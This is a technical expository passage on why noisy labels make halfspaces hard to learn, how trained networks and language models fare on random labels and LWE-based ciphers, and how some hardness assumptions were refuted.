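The problem is easier when the data lie at least some distance γ, called the margin, from the boundaries, for data of unit scale in d dimensions. Diakonikolas, Ma and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning Intersections of Two Margin Halfspaces under Factorizable Distributions* that the best general algorithms for two halfspaces run in time d^(O(log 1/γ)), which is only slightly more than polynomial. No algorithm can improve on this if it learns about the labels only through their average correlation with functions of the input. Their new algorithm is faster, but only for distributions that satisfy a factorization condition. Whether two halfspaces with a margin can be learned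 in polynomial time on every distribution remains open.

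## Why does noise in the labels make even linear predictors hard to learn?

The proofs of the previous section concern clean data, on which a single halfspace is easy to learn. In the agnostic setting, the learner has to come close to OPT, the error of the best halfspace. The additive version of this goal is a predictor h with

error(h) ≤ OPT + ε,

and the multiplicative version is

error(h) ≤ C · OPT + ε

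for some factor C above 1. Researchers call the misfit "noise", but the word covers any disagreement between the labels and the best halfspace. Somebody may have recorded a label wrongly, or the true rule may simply not be linear.

### One bad label

In the earlier example with six points, we added a second halfspace to fit the negative label of (4, 4). Suppose instead that this label is a mistake. The original line, x₁ + x₂ = 2, still classifies five of the six points correctly, so OPT on this sample is 1/6. But the linear program's six inequalities have no common solution, and solving it shows only that. Dropping either (4, 4) or (2, 2) makes the remaining points separable. With six points we can try every option, but with 1,000 examples, of which 10 are wrong, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose the ten to drop.

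Practitioners usually keep all the inequalities and minimize the total amount by which the predictor violates them. This total is the hinge loss, and each example contributes max(0, 1 − y · score) to it. The loss is convex, so it is easy to minimize, but the predictor that minimizes it can be a bad classifier. Take 100 positive points at x = 1, 100 negative points at x = −1, and one point at x = 1,000 with a wrong negative label. Predicting positive when x > 0 makes one mistake in 201. But if the score is x, the mislabeled point alone has a loss of 1,001. A constant score of −1 has a loss of 2 on each positive point and 0 on the others, for a total of 200, which is the lowest that any weight and threshold can achieve. Minimizing the hinge loss therefore produces a predictor that always predicts negative and is wrong on 100 of the 201 points.

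Very small amounts of noise are manageable. If OPT is at most about (log d)/d, a sample of a few times d examples has a reasonable chance, one over a polynomial in d, of containing no bad label. A learner can keep drawing samples, run the linear program on each, and test the results on fresh data. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (Daniely, 2015) reports that the best algorithms for arbitrary distributions beat a coin flip only up to this noise level, which is about 0.7% in 1,000 dimensions.

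### Almost perfect halfspaces that nobody can find

Finding the halfspace that makes the fewest mistakes on a sample has been known to be NP-hard since Richard Karp's 1972 paper, but finding an approximate answer might still have been easy. Before 2006, even when some halfspace was right on nearly all the examples, no known efficient algorithm could find one that was right on 51% of them, but nobody had ruled out an efficient algorithm that reached 99.9%.

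Guruswami and Raghavendra (2006) closed this gap by proving that, for any constants ε, δ > 0, it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that correctly labels a fraction 1/2 + δ of a set of examples with Boolean inputs, even when some halfspace correctly labels a fraction 1 − ε of them. Either "always yes" or "always no" is right on at least half of any sample, so an efficient proper learner can guarantee essentially nothing beyond that. Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues (2006), in *New Results for Learning Noisy Parities and Halfspaces*, independently proved a version in which ε and δ both shrink with the dimension d, as 2^(−√log d). They needed the stronger assumption that NP-hard problems have no quasi-polynomial-time algorithms, meaning algorithms whose running time is 2 to a power of log d.

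With noisy labels, letting the learner use a moderately larger class does not remove the hardness of proper learning, although a larger class did so for three-term DNF formulas. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) considers data whose labels almost all match a single AND of variables and negated variables. Such ANDs are among the simplest halfspaces, and a learner can find one from clean data by crossing off variables. With a little noise, it is NP-hard to find any halfspace that beats a coin flip by a constant margin. *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds* (2017) shows that learning noisy halfspaces remains hard even if the learner may output the sign of a polynomial of any constant degree.

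These proofs do not cover a learner that may output any efficient predictor. For that case Daniely used random formulas.

### Daniely's theorem

A K-XOR formula is a list of constraints on n Boolean variables. Each constraint requires the exclusive-or of K variables, some of which may be negated, to be true. If some assignment satisfies every constraint, Gaussian elimination finds it. If the constraints are random and numerous, even the best assignment satisfies only about half of them. Daniely assumes that no efficient algorithm can distinguish such random formulas from formulas in which some assignment satisfies a fixed fraction, greater than half, of the constraints. The assumption covers every K and formulas with up to n^(c·√K·log K) constraints, for some constant c > 0.

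Under this assumption, for all constants η > 0 and c > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves error at most 1/2 − 1/n^c on every distribution over {±1}ⁿ × {±1} with OPT ≤ η. So even if some halfspace is right 99.99% of the time, no efficient learner can guarantee a noticeable advantage over a coin flip. Earlier results for improper learners only ruled out efficient algorithms that guarantee error OPT + ε, so there could still have been one whose error was always within a factor of 1.001 of the best halfspace's. Daniely's theorem rules out every constant factor.

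The proof turns a learner into a test for random formulas:

1. Each constraint becomes an example. With probability one half we leave it alone and label it "true". Otherwise we negate its first variable and label it "false". If the formula was random, the labels are now independent coin flips. If some assignment satisfied 99% of the constraints, the rule "this assignment satisfies the constraint" labels 99% of the examples correctly.
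2. We approximate that rule by the sign of a polynomial. Write the K values in a constraint as ±1. Their exclusive-or depends only on their sum. For K = 100 and random values, the sum is an even number that lies between −30 and 30 about 99.8% of the time. A polynomial of degree 30 can take the correct sign at all 31 of these numbers, whereas a polynomial that is right on every input needs degree 100.
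3. We add products of coordinates to the input, as Klivans and Sherstov did for decryption, so that the polynomial becomes a halfspace.
4. Somebody could design a formula whose constraints often have unusual sums, on which the polynomial is wrong. Before running the learner, we therefore count how often each small set of variables occurs together. If the counts differ from those of a random formula, we answer "not random" immediately.
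5. We run the learner. On coin-flip labels it fails, by the counting argument of the previous section. On the other formulas a halfspace is right on about 98% of the examples, so the learner must beat chance.

The approximation in the second step makes the theorem strong. The learner may use any number of examples polynomial in N, the enlarged number of coordinates, and all of them must come from the formula. For K = 10,000, sums rarely exceed 300, so N is about n^300. In a simplified version of the theorem, Daniely assumes that formulas with n^(K/4) constraints are hard, which here gives n^2,500, or about N⁸ examples. For K = 1,000,000, the same calculation gives N⁸³. A large enough K therefore provides enough examples for any polynomial requirement.

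Daniely lowers OPT from 2% to any constant by replacing single constraints with the majority vote of several. If K may also grow with n, OPT can tend to zero at the rate 2^(−(log n)^(1−ν)) for any small ν > 0.

*Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (Tiegel, 2022) reached the same conclusion from the hardness of the lattice problems behind LWE. The construction again uses "parallel pancakes", with alternating bumps of positive and negative examples. A polynomial of limited degree, which becomes a halfspace in the same way as before, can label the central bumps correctly but gets the negative bumps far from the centre wrong. Those outer negative bumps are the noise, and they hold so little probability that OPT tends to zero.

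In Tiegel's distribution, a definite rule determines every label, so none is random in the ordinary sense. At any given point, the best halfspace is therefore either always right or always wrong, and it fails to capture a small part of the rule.

### Gaussian inputs and polynomial regression

Both constructions depend on contrived inputs, in which many coordinates are products of others. Much of the later research is on Gaussian inputs, whose d coordinates are independent standard normals, with labels that are still arbitrary.

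Kalai, Klivans and colleagues (2006), in *Agnostically Learning Halfspaces*, gave the first algorithm that reaches OPT + ε in polynomial time for every constant ε under assumptions of this kind, including inputs uniform on the Boolean cube or the unit sphere. It takes three steps:

1. Expand each input into all products of at most r coordinates, with repetition allowed.
2. Find the polynomial p of degree at most r that minimizes the average of |p(x) − y| over the sample. This is a linear program.
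3. Output sign(p(x) − t), with the threshold t between −1 and 1 that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample.

The regression works because low-degree polynomials approximate halfspaces well on average over Gaussian inputs. Let f be the best halfspace, and let q be a polynomial for which the average of |q(x) − f(x)| is at most ε. The average of |f(x) − y| is 2 · OPT, since the difference is 2 where f is wrong and 0 elsewhere. So q has average loss at most 2 · OPT + ε, and the regression finds a polynomial p that does about as well. If we choose the threshold t at random between −1 and 1, the prediction at x is wrong with probability at most |p(x) − y|/2. The error averaged over t is therefore at most OPT + ε/2, and the best t does at least as well. This leaves ε/2 for sampling error if the target is OPT + ε. The regression uses absolute differences because squared differences would guarantee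 only a constant multiple of OPT.

The original analysis required degree r of order 1/ε⁴, and a 2010 paper by Ilias Diakonikolas and other colleagues reduced this to 1/ε². The running time is then d^(O(1/ε²)), which is polynomial in d for fixed ε. Racca, Sanyal and Singhal (2026), in *Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning*, use the same degree and count the features as the binomial coefficient "d + r choose r". With the hidden constant set to 1, so that r = 1/ε², the counts are as follows:

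| Input coordinates | ε = 0.25 (r = 16) | ε = 0.2 (r = 25) | ε = 0.1 (r = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 million | 184 million | 4.7 × 10¹³ |
| 100 | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 9.1 × 10⁵⁸ |
| 1,000 | 5.5 × 10³⁴ | 8.9 × 10⁴⁹ | 1.4 × 10¹⁴⁴ |

The number of examples needed grows with the number of features. The algorithm is practical for 10 inputs and a large error tolerance ε, but it is already infeasible for 100 inputs.

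*Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area* (Pesenti, Slot and Wiedmer, March 2026) extended the improvement, from 1/ε⁴ to roughly 1/ε², to much richer classes. The bound depends on a classifier's Gaussian surface area Γ, which measures how fast the Gaussian probability of its "yes" region grows as we thicken the region slightly. A halfspace has Γ of at most about 0.4, and an intersection of k halfspaces has Γ of order √(log k).

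The proof first smooths the classifier by replacing its value at each point with an average over random perturbations of that point. It then discards all terms of degree above r from the smoothed function. More smoothing increases the error from the first step but reduces the error from the second, and the best balance gives r of order Γ² · log(1/ε)/ε². For intersections of k halfspaces, the exponent of d falls from order (log k)/ε⁴ to order (log k)/ε², up to a factor of log(1/ε).

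For single halfspaces, this only recovers the 2010 bound with an extra logarithmic factor, but Pesenti and colleagues give an explicit constant. A degree of about 8 · ln(2/ε)/ε² is sufficient, or roughly 2,400 for ε = 0.1, so the table, if anything, overstates what the theory guarantees.

### Stripes that look like coin flips

For some time, it was unclear whether a better algorithm could avoid the exponent 1/ε². Klivans and Kothari (2014), in *Embedding Hard Learning Problems into Gaussian Space*, gave the first hardness result for Gaussian inputs that covers arbitrary predictors. They derived a lower bound of d^(Ω(log(1/ε))) from the problem of learning sparse parities with noisy labels. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, the exponent in this bound is about 5, while the regression algorithm's is 10,000.

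*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren, 2023) nearly closed the gap with a reduction from LWE. The reduction divides space into parallel stripes perpendicular to a secret vector s and labels them alternately +1 and −1, so the label of x is +1 when the inner product of x and s, rounded down, is even. If LWE is hard, no efficient algorithm can distinguish these labels from coin flips.

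A halfspace nevertheless has a slight advantage on the stripes. Let each stripe be 0.1 wide, and place the halfspace's boundary at the centre of the Gaussian, between a positive and a negative stripe. The Gaussian density falls with distance from the centre, so on the positive side each positive stripe holds slightly more probability than the negative stripe just beyond it. On the other side the reverse is true. Together, these differences lower the error to about 0.48. A learner with ε = 0.01 would have to achieve error 0.49 on the stripes. Every predictor has error 0.5 on coin flips, so the learner's error would show which kind of data it had received.

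The theorem assumes that LWE takes nearly exponential time. Then for any constants c > 0 and α < 2, and any ε ≤ 1/(log d)^(1/2+c), every algorithm that achieves OPT + ε needs time at least

d^(Ω((1/(ε√log d))^α)),

up to a ceiling of 2^(d^0.99), which has to be there because brute force always works in roughly exponential time. When ε shrinks like a small power of 1/d, the factor √log d is negligible, and the exponent is close to the 1/ε² of polynomial regression. Diakonikolas and colleagues also prove a similar bound for fitting a single ReLU unit to arbitrary labels under squared loss. The smallest possible neural network is thus hard to fit optimally, even on Gaussian inputs.

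In simultaneous work, Tiegel obtained a very similar bound for much smaller values of ε, around 1/√d. The hard halfspace in that proof is "homogeneous", meaning that its boundary passes through the origin. Diakonikolas and colleagues cover larger ε, but their argument compares two parallel halfspaces, at least one of which misses the origin, so it left open whether homogeneous halfspaces are easier to learn at those values of ε. In April 2026, Huang and Juba showed in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* that they are not. They write the alternating labels as a square wave, expand it into sines, and prove that the first sine alone gives a homogeneous halfspace a sufficient advantage. If LWE takes nearly exponential time, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a homogeneous halfspace with error OPT + 1/(log d)^(1/2+c).

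### What efficient algorithms can still guarantee

In the example with stripes, even the best halfspace is wrong 48% of the time. Tiegel notes that OPT is very close to 1/2 in all known lower bounds for Gaussian inputs, and calls finding bounds without this property very desirable. The Gaussian results therefore show that it is hard to detect a faint linear signal among labels that look random. Unlike the theorems for arbitrary distributions, they do not show that nearly linear data are hard to learn.

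When OPT is small and the inputs are Gaussian, several efficient algorithms achieve low error. Their error is at most C · OPT + ε for a constant C, and they run in time polynomial in d and 1/ε. The algorithm of Racca and colleagues needs only about d/ε² examples, up to constants and logarithms. For d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this is on the order of 100,000, compared with the 10¹⁴⁴ features in the table. The algorithm outputs a halfspace and is differentially private, meaning that no single training example has much influence on the output. The lower bounds apply to cases such as OPT = 0.48, where C · OPT is close to or above 1/2, so the guarantee is little or no better than random guessing.

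Minimizing a convex loss is not enough to guarantee an error within a constant factor of OPT, so the algorithms that achieve this use more elaborate methods. Huang and Juba cite a 2020 result that no method that minimizes a nondecreasing convex loss can guarantee a factor that grows more slowly than √(log(1/OPT)), even on Gaussian inputs.

The location of the errors matters more than their number. If every label flips independently with the same probability below one half, efficient algorithms learn halfspaces on every distribution, because the errors cannot be arranged to hide the boundary. Massart noise is an intermediate model, in which an adversary chooses a separate flipping probability for each point, up to a cap below one half. *Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (Kou and Meka, 2025) lists efficient algorithms for this model on well-behaved inputs, such as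 the uniform distribution on a sphere. Reductions from LWE also give hardness results for Massart noise on arbitrary distributions.

A wide enough margin makes it easier to learn a halfspace from noisy labels. Suppose the data has unit scale, we count a halfspace as wrong on every point within distance γ of its boundary, and we ask the learner to match the best halfspace under this stricter count. Projecting the data onto roughly 1/γ² random directions nearly preserves each point's score and leaves few enough dimensions to search a fine grid of halfspaces. This takes time exponential in about 1/γ² but polynomial in d, so it is efficient for constant γ. It is not efficient if γ can shrink like one over a polynomial in d, and Daniely's hardness theorem holds for data with such margins.

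Smoothed agnostic learning, which Chandrasekaran and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies a similar idea without requiring a margin. The learner's predictor still has to do well on the original data, but its benchmark is now

OPT_σ = the lowest error of any halfspace on randomly perturbed inputs with the original labels.

The 2024 version perturbs inputs by adding Gaussian noise. In November 2025, Kou and Meka adapted it to Boolean inputs by flipping each bit independently with probability σ. In a majority vote among 101 bits with σ = 0.01, about one bit flips on average. A single flip can reverse a 51 to 50 vote, but a reversal of a 66 to 35 vote is practically impossible. A halfspace that classifies most of its data by narrow votes thus has a high smoothed error, and the learner no longer has to match its accuracy on the unperturbed inputs.

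Kou and Meka prove that polynomial regression on n Boolean inputs reaches OPT_σ + ε in time n^(poly(1/(σε))) if the inputs have light tails, meaning that a weighted sum of the bits is rarely much larger than its typical size. Previous algorithms for Boolean inputs needed much stronger conditions, such as independent or symmetrically distributed bits. As σ approaches 0, OPT_σ approaches OPT and the exponent goes to infinity, so the result does not conflict with the hardness theorems.

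### Real data never fit exactly

The agnostic setting describes practical machine learning better than the realizable one. Huang and Juba note that real data are often too complex for a halfspace to capture. People disagree about labels, and the recorded inputs may leave out something that matters.

One response is to enlarge the class until some member fits the data almost perfectly, but this leads to neural networks and intersections of halfspaces, which are hard to learn even from clean data. Daniely notes that an algorithm that beats chance whenever some halfspace is nearly perfect would also yield a quasi-polynomial-time learner for constant-depth circuits, a far richer class, from clean data. This is because a halfspace over products of the inputs can imitate such a circuit on all but a small fraction of inputs, so data that a halfspace fits nearly perfectly may come from a much more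 complicated rule.

These theorems concern the worst case and do not predict that a linear classifier will fail on any particular data set. If it labels 95% of fresh examples correctly, it has succeeded. If training ends at 55% accuracy, a halfspace with 99% accuracy may still exist, and the NP-hardness results imply that no efficient algorithm can determine this in general unless P = NP.

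## What have trained networks achieved, and does it contradict the theorems?

One way to test whether training is as hard in practice as these theorems suggest is to train one network on data labeled by another. A perfect predictor then exists, so if training fails, it is because the search did not find one. Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir ran such a test with depth-two networks in *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (2014). They generated random inputs with 150 coordinates and labeled them using a network with 60 hidden ReLU units and random weights. They then used stochastic gradient descent to train new networks with 60, 120, 240 and 480 hidden units on this data.

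Training converged much faster in the networks that were larger than necessary. Livni and colleagues do not claim that a network with exactly 60 units would never fit the data. Shalev-Shwartz showed the plot, which covers 100,000 iterations, on a slide titled "Hope". The result is encouraging because depth-two networks are hard to learn in the worst case. But the experiment used random inputs and random target weights, whereas hardness proofs use carefully constructed ones.

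Livni and colleagues also trained networks with 40 hidden units to recognize pedestrians, using half of a collection of 200,000 small image patches. Networks whose units square their input did slightly better than networks of ReLU units. A depth-two network of squaring units computes a quadratic polynomial, which is a linear predictor over pairwise products of the inputs. The better result on this data therefore came from a class that is easy to learn.

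### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image classifiers on data with nothing to learn. They took CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one. They left all the training settings unchanged. The table gives their results in percent, without techniques that discourage overfitting, such as penalties on large weights:

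| Network | Weights | True labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100.0 / 85.75 | 100.0 / 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 100.0 / 76.07 | 99.82 / 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers, fully connected | 1,735,178 | 100.0 / 52.39 | 100.0 / 10.48 |
| One hidden layer, fully connected | 1,209,866 | 100.0 / 50.51 | 99.34 / 10.61 |

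Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels and classified 0.11% of the test set correctly.

Blum and Rivest's NP-hardness theorem is about fitting a sample with a network of only three units. Practical networks avoid this problem because they are far larger than the sample requires, so high training error is rarely the obstacle. Zhang and colleagues prove that a depth-two ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n points in d dimensions. For CIFAR10, that is about 102,000 weights, less than a tenth as many as in the smallest network in the table.

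None of this conflicts with the hardness proofs, which concern predictions on new examples. A network that memorized a million ciphertexts and their decrypted bits would have zero training error but would not help Eve decrypt new ones. Test accuracy on random labels was about 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes.

The experiment does rule out one simple explanation of why networks predict well, which is that they can in effect represent only simple rules. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that training error on random labels would then have been high. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the reason training is easy must differ from the reason trained networks generalize.

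The computer scientist Boaz Barak gives a related thought experiment in *Puzzles of modern machine learning*, a 2019 post on the blog Windows on Theory. Suppose a network is large enough to fit 20n arbitrary labels, and we train it on n correctly labelled examples and 19n mislabelled ones. It will fit the n correct examples perfectly but do worse than a coin flip on new data. A network with low training loss can therefore predict very well or very badly, depending on which solution gradient descent finds.

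All four networks in the table fit the true labels perfectly, but their test accuracy ranges from 50% to 86%. The two best are convolutional. They apply the same small filters at every position in the image, a design that builds in some knowledge about pictures. Zhang and colleagues also tried kernel methods, which are linear predictors over fixed features. One of these reached 54% on the raw pixels, slightly more than the fully connected networks. A linear predictor over features from 32,000 random convolutional filters reached 83%, or 85% with a penalty on large weights. On CIFAR10, at least, methods that learning theory already understood could achieve much of what neural networks achieved in 2016.

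### Networks trained to break LWE

Cryptographers rely on LWE because they believe it is hard, whereas photographs were not designed to be hard to classify. Training a network on LWE samples therefore tests gradient descent on the kind of problem the theorems address. In *SALSA*, Wenger, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict b from a, using many pairs (a, b) with the same secret s.

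The first experiments used no noise. With one coordinate, the network learned to multiply by the secret modulo q, but it needed between 10 and 50 times as many examples as there are possible inputs. With two coordinates, it reached over 90% accuracy for q = 251, 367 and 967, but only 30% for q = 1,471. Beyond two coordinates, every model failed, and extra layers or width did not help. Gaussian elimination can recover a secret with n coordinates from little more than n noiseless examples.

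The attack works when the secret is *binary* (all entries are 0 or 1) and *sparse* (nearly all entries are 0). Suppose q = 17, as in the toy cipher, and we add 8 to one coordinate of a. Then b moves by 8 if the matching entry of s is 1 and stays the same if it is 0. Wenger and colleagues can therefore recover the secret by changing one coordinate at a time and watching the network's predictions. The predictions need to be only somewhat better than chance, so the attack often succeeds soon after the network starts to learn.

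In this way they recovered secrets with three 1s in up to 128 dimensions, and with four 1s in fewer than 70. But there are only 341,376 ways to place three 1s among 128 positions, and the network needed about five million examples and 46 hours. Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues (2026) note in *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression* that exhaustive search could have found every secret SALSA recovered.

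The difficulty comes from the modulus, because without it, finding s from noisy equations is ordinary linear regression. When the secret contains few 1s, the sum of the selected coordinates seldom passes q more than once or twice, so b is close to a linear function of a. With more 1s, the sum wraps around repeatedly, which produces the alternating blocks that made decryption hard to learn. Wenger and colleagues tested this explanation in 50 dimensions by restricting the coordinates of a to values far below q. With this restriction, they recovered secrets with up to fifteen 1s instead of four.

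Later versions of SALSA reduce the wrapping with lattice reduction, a standard tool of cryptanalysis. It adds and subtracts the intercepted equations so that many coordinates of a become small, at the cost of more noise. Small coordinates contribute little to the sum, and the network mainly has to find the 1s that belong to the remaining, unreduced coordinates. Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2025), in *TAPAS*, published five data sets prepared like this, which took about 42 million processor hours to compute. Their baseline results for binary secrets show how much depends on the preparation:

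| Dimension | Size of modulus | Unreduced coordinates | Most 1s in a recovered secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 20 bits | 37 | 33 |
| 512 | 12 bits | 411 | 6 |
| 512 | 28 bits | 225 | 9 |
| 512 | 41 bits | 69 | 63 |
| 1,024 | 26 bits | 750 | 5 |

With a larger modulus, lattice reduction shrinks more of the coordinates, and the trained network can cope with many more 1s.

In April 2026, Alfarano and colleagues raised the records to 70 ones in 256 dimensions and 75 in 512, using up to 400 million examples and showing many of them repeatedly. The attack as a whole is far more efficient than exhaustive search, which would take about 10⁹¹ attempts for a secret with 75 ones in 512 dimensions, but most of the improvement comes from the lattice reduction. On unreduced data in 64 dimensions, the best result with noise was a secret with six ones, which took 50 million examples shown 20 times each.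 There are only about 75 million such secrets to try. The number of guesses needed stayed about the same when Alfarano and colleagues made the model deeper and wider.

Real encryption schemes use much denser secrets. *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors* (Wenger, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) used the dimension and modulus of Kyber, a standardized scheme based on a variant of LWE. It reported recovering secrets with 9 to 11 nonzero entries in 28 to 36 hours, while a classical lattice attack recovered none in over 1,100 hours. But Kyber draws each entry of its secret from the numbers −3 to 3, and in 512 dimensions about 350 entries are nonzero. These attacks are a reason to avoid sparse secrets, but they do not solve the general LWE problem, on which the hardness theorems rely.

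### Language models that read the cipher

A language model can attack a cipher without any training on its ciphertexts. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in July 2026, when such models had already begun to resolve open conjectures in mathematics. Most of its 191 tasks are based on candidates from past competitions for encryption standards. In each task, the model reads a scheme's source code, looks for a weakness and writes an attack program, which must win a game against freshly generated secrets. In some games, which resemble Eve's problem of guessing an encrypted bit, the program must win at least 17 of 20 rounds.

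The models broke 32 to 42 of the 49 schemes with known practical attacks, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did best. Fluri and colleagues had found no published attack fast enough to meet the same standard for the other 142, yet each model broke the full-strength versions of 6 to 12 of them. Two models independently discovered that SpoC, a scheme for encrypting and authenticating messages, skips a scrambling step when the message is empty, so two well-chosen queries are enough to recover the 128-bit key.

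The models that found these attacks were trained by gradient descent, so the attacks show how much such training can now achieve. But finding an attack is different from learning to decrypt from examples. In SRTPI, one of the broken schemes, decryption is an affine function modulo 2, so each output bit is the parity of certain input bits or the opposite of that parity. Gradient descent has great trouble learning parities from examples (a later section explains why). A model that reads the source code can recognize the affine structure and break the scheme with linear algebra.

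None of the full-strength breaks that Fluri and colleagues describe solves LWE. All five models broke LIMA, which is based on a variant of LWE, but they exploited a gap in the specification that is unrelated to the underlying problem. Cryptographic assumptions cover every efficient algorithm, including any that a language model writes. If a model found a fast algorithm for LWE, the reductions in the previous sections would remain valid, but the assumption they start from would be false.

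### Why both can be true

Hardness, as defined earlier, only means that each efficient algorithm fails on some target f and some distribution D. Refuting a hardness theorem would require one efficient algorithm that succeeds for every f and every D. Practitioners have found efficient algorithms that succeed for many f and D that people care about, and the cases that defeat these algorithms may never come up in practice. If the assumptions hold, though, such cases exist and are easy to generate. In the proofs based on ciphers, a randomly chosen key is enough to defeat every efficient learner, so the hard cases are artificial but not rare within these constructions. In the LWE experiments, training also fails when the secret is dense.

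The theorems are also asymptotic. They describe how running time grows with the input size n, so a network trained on inputs of one fixed size cannot contradict them. A commenter on Barak's post, signing as Sanjeev, doubts that asymptotic statements suit machine learning. A camera with ten times the resolution produces many more pixels, but telling cats from dogs remains essentially the same problem, so it is unclear what n should be. Reductions that turn a problem of size n into one of size n² then lose much of their meaning. Barak agrees that care is needed, but replies that the difference between polynomial and exponential growth usually corresponds to something real.

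### What still needs explaining

Practical data are "not the worst case," but this explains very little. To explain why training succeeds, one would have to identify a property that images and texts have and decryption lacks, and then prove that gradient descent succeeds whenever the property holds. Barak, who credits the question to the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, asks why natural data suit neural networks so well when the same networks struggle with parities. One suggestion in the post is that natural concepts are robust to small changes in the input, and such concepts tend to correlate with simple polynomials. Another is that human languages have evolved to suit neural networks, and Barak speculates that on another planet the meaning of a sentence might depend on whether it has an odd or even number of letters.

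It is also puzzling that one general method finds useful structure so often. Part of the explanation may be that the method is less general than it looks. Engineers choose the architecture to suit the data, and in the experiments on CIFAR10, a convolutional network beat a fully connected one of similar size by more than 30 percentage points. Engineers also abandon projects on which training fails, so the published record favours problems that suit the method. Even so, gradient descent works on photographs, text and computer code, which have little in common on the surface.

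Shalev-Shwartz listed three ways around the hardness results: change the problem, add assumptions, or give up worst-case analysis. In more detail, there are five premises that an explanation could drop:

- The *complexity assumption*, such as the hardness of LWE, might be false.
- The *inputs* might be better behaved than in the proofs, which often use contrived distributions, such as ciphertexts with products of their bits appended.
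- The *target* might be simpler than the worst member of its class. A network that recognizes cats need not resemble one that decrypts messages.
- The *size of the network* need not be fixed in advance. This matters for theorems about proper learning, such as Blum and Rivest's. Theorems about improper learning already allow the learner to output a larger network, so extra units alone cannot get around them.
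- The *supervision* might consist of more than a single label for each input. A language model learns to predict every next word of a text, and some of those texts spell out the intermediate steps of a calculation as well as its result.

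## Could the assumptions behind the hardness results be false?

Most theorems about improper learning in the previous sections show that a class is hard to learn if some other problem is hard. (The exceptions cover only restricted learners, such as those that see averages instead of examples.) Nobody has proved that any of these other problems is hard, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. If one of these assumptions turned out to be false, the theorems that rely on it would no longer show that their classes are hard to learn, though the classes might still be hard for some other reason. An assumption from 2014 about random constraints has already turned out to be false.

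### An assumption that failed

In 2014, Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz assumed that random formulas are hard to refute for many types of constraint, not only for K-SAT. They measured how complicated a type is by the number of variables one must fix to be sure of violating a constraint. For an OR of K literals, this number is K. Roughly, they assumed that once the number is large enough, no efficient algorithm can refute random formulas, even with n^100 constraints. From this they derived that DNF formulas, intersections of ω(1) halfspaces and halfspaces with noisy labels are hard to learn.

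Sarah Allen, Ryan O'Donnell and David Witmer refuted the assumption a year later, in *How to Refute a Random CSP*. To see the idea in a simple case, suppose there are 100,000 random constraints on 1,000 variables, and each constraint requires at least two of its three literals to be true. An assignment that satisfies them all makes at least 200,000 of the 300,000 literals true. But each variable appears about 300 times, negated in about half of them, and the better of its two values makes about 157 of these literals true on average. No assignment can therefore make many more than 157,000 literals true, so the formula has no solution.

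This count fails if a constraint allows a mixture of patterns in which each position is true half the time. One can then examine pairs, triples and larger groups of positions. Allen and colleagues proved that slightly more than n^(t/2) constraints are enough for an efficient refutation if, for some t ≥ 2, no mixture of the allowed patterns looks like independent fair coin flips on every group of t positions. The 2014 assumption excluded constraints as easy to refute as the majority vote above, but it covered some types for which t stays small no matter how complex they become by the 2014 measure.

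K-SAT resists this attack as well as any constraint on K literals can. Every pattern with an odd number of true literals satisfies an OR, and a random pattern of this kind is uniformly random on any K − 1 positions. The attack must therefore use all K positions together and needs about n^(K/2) clauses, as it does for K-XOR.

The later proofs started from these safer constraints. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz recovered hardness for DNF formulas with ω(log n) terms from random K-SAT, and Daniely recovered it for noisy halfspaces from random K-XOR. The result for ω(1) halfspaces had no new proof until 2021, when Daniely and Vardi derived it from local pseudorandom generators. With that proof, the main conclusions of 2014 no longer depended on their original assumption.

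### Random formulas and local generators

The K-SAT assumption allows K to grow with the number of clauses the learner needs. If a learner needs n^20 clauses, the proof can use K = 50, for which the known refutation algorithms need about n^25 clauses. In 2017, Pravesh Kothari and colleagues proved that sum-of-squares algorithms, a powerful family that includes many of the known methods for such problems, cannot do much better.

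That is good evidence, but sum-of-squares algorithms also fail on random XOR formulas without noise, which Gaussian elimination solves easily. Gaussian elimination doesn't break Daniely's assumption, because the assumption allows some constraints to be violated, but another algebraic method might.

Local generators face the same two dangers, since each output bit constrains the secret seed. If the function P is a plain exclusive-or, Gaussian elimination recovers the seed. More generally, if P is a polynomial of degree e modulo 2, an attacker can treat every product of up to e seed bits as a new unknown, and about n^e output bits then give enough linear equations to solve for the seed. A secure P needs a high degree and must also look balanced on small groups of positions, so Applebaum and Lovett combined an exclusive-or, which provides the balance, with a majority vote, which provides the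 degree. They proved that suitable functions resist broad classes of linear and algebraic attacks, but not that they resist every efficient attack.

### Unstructured lattices

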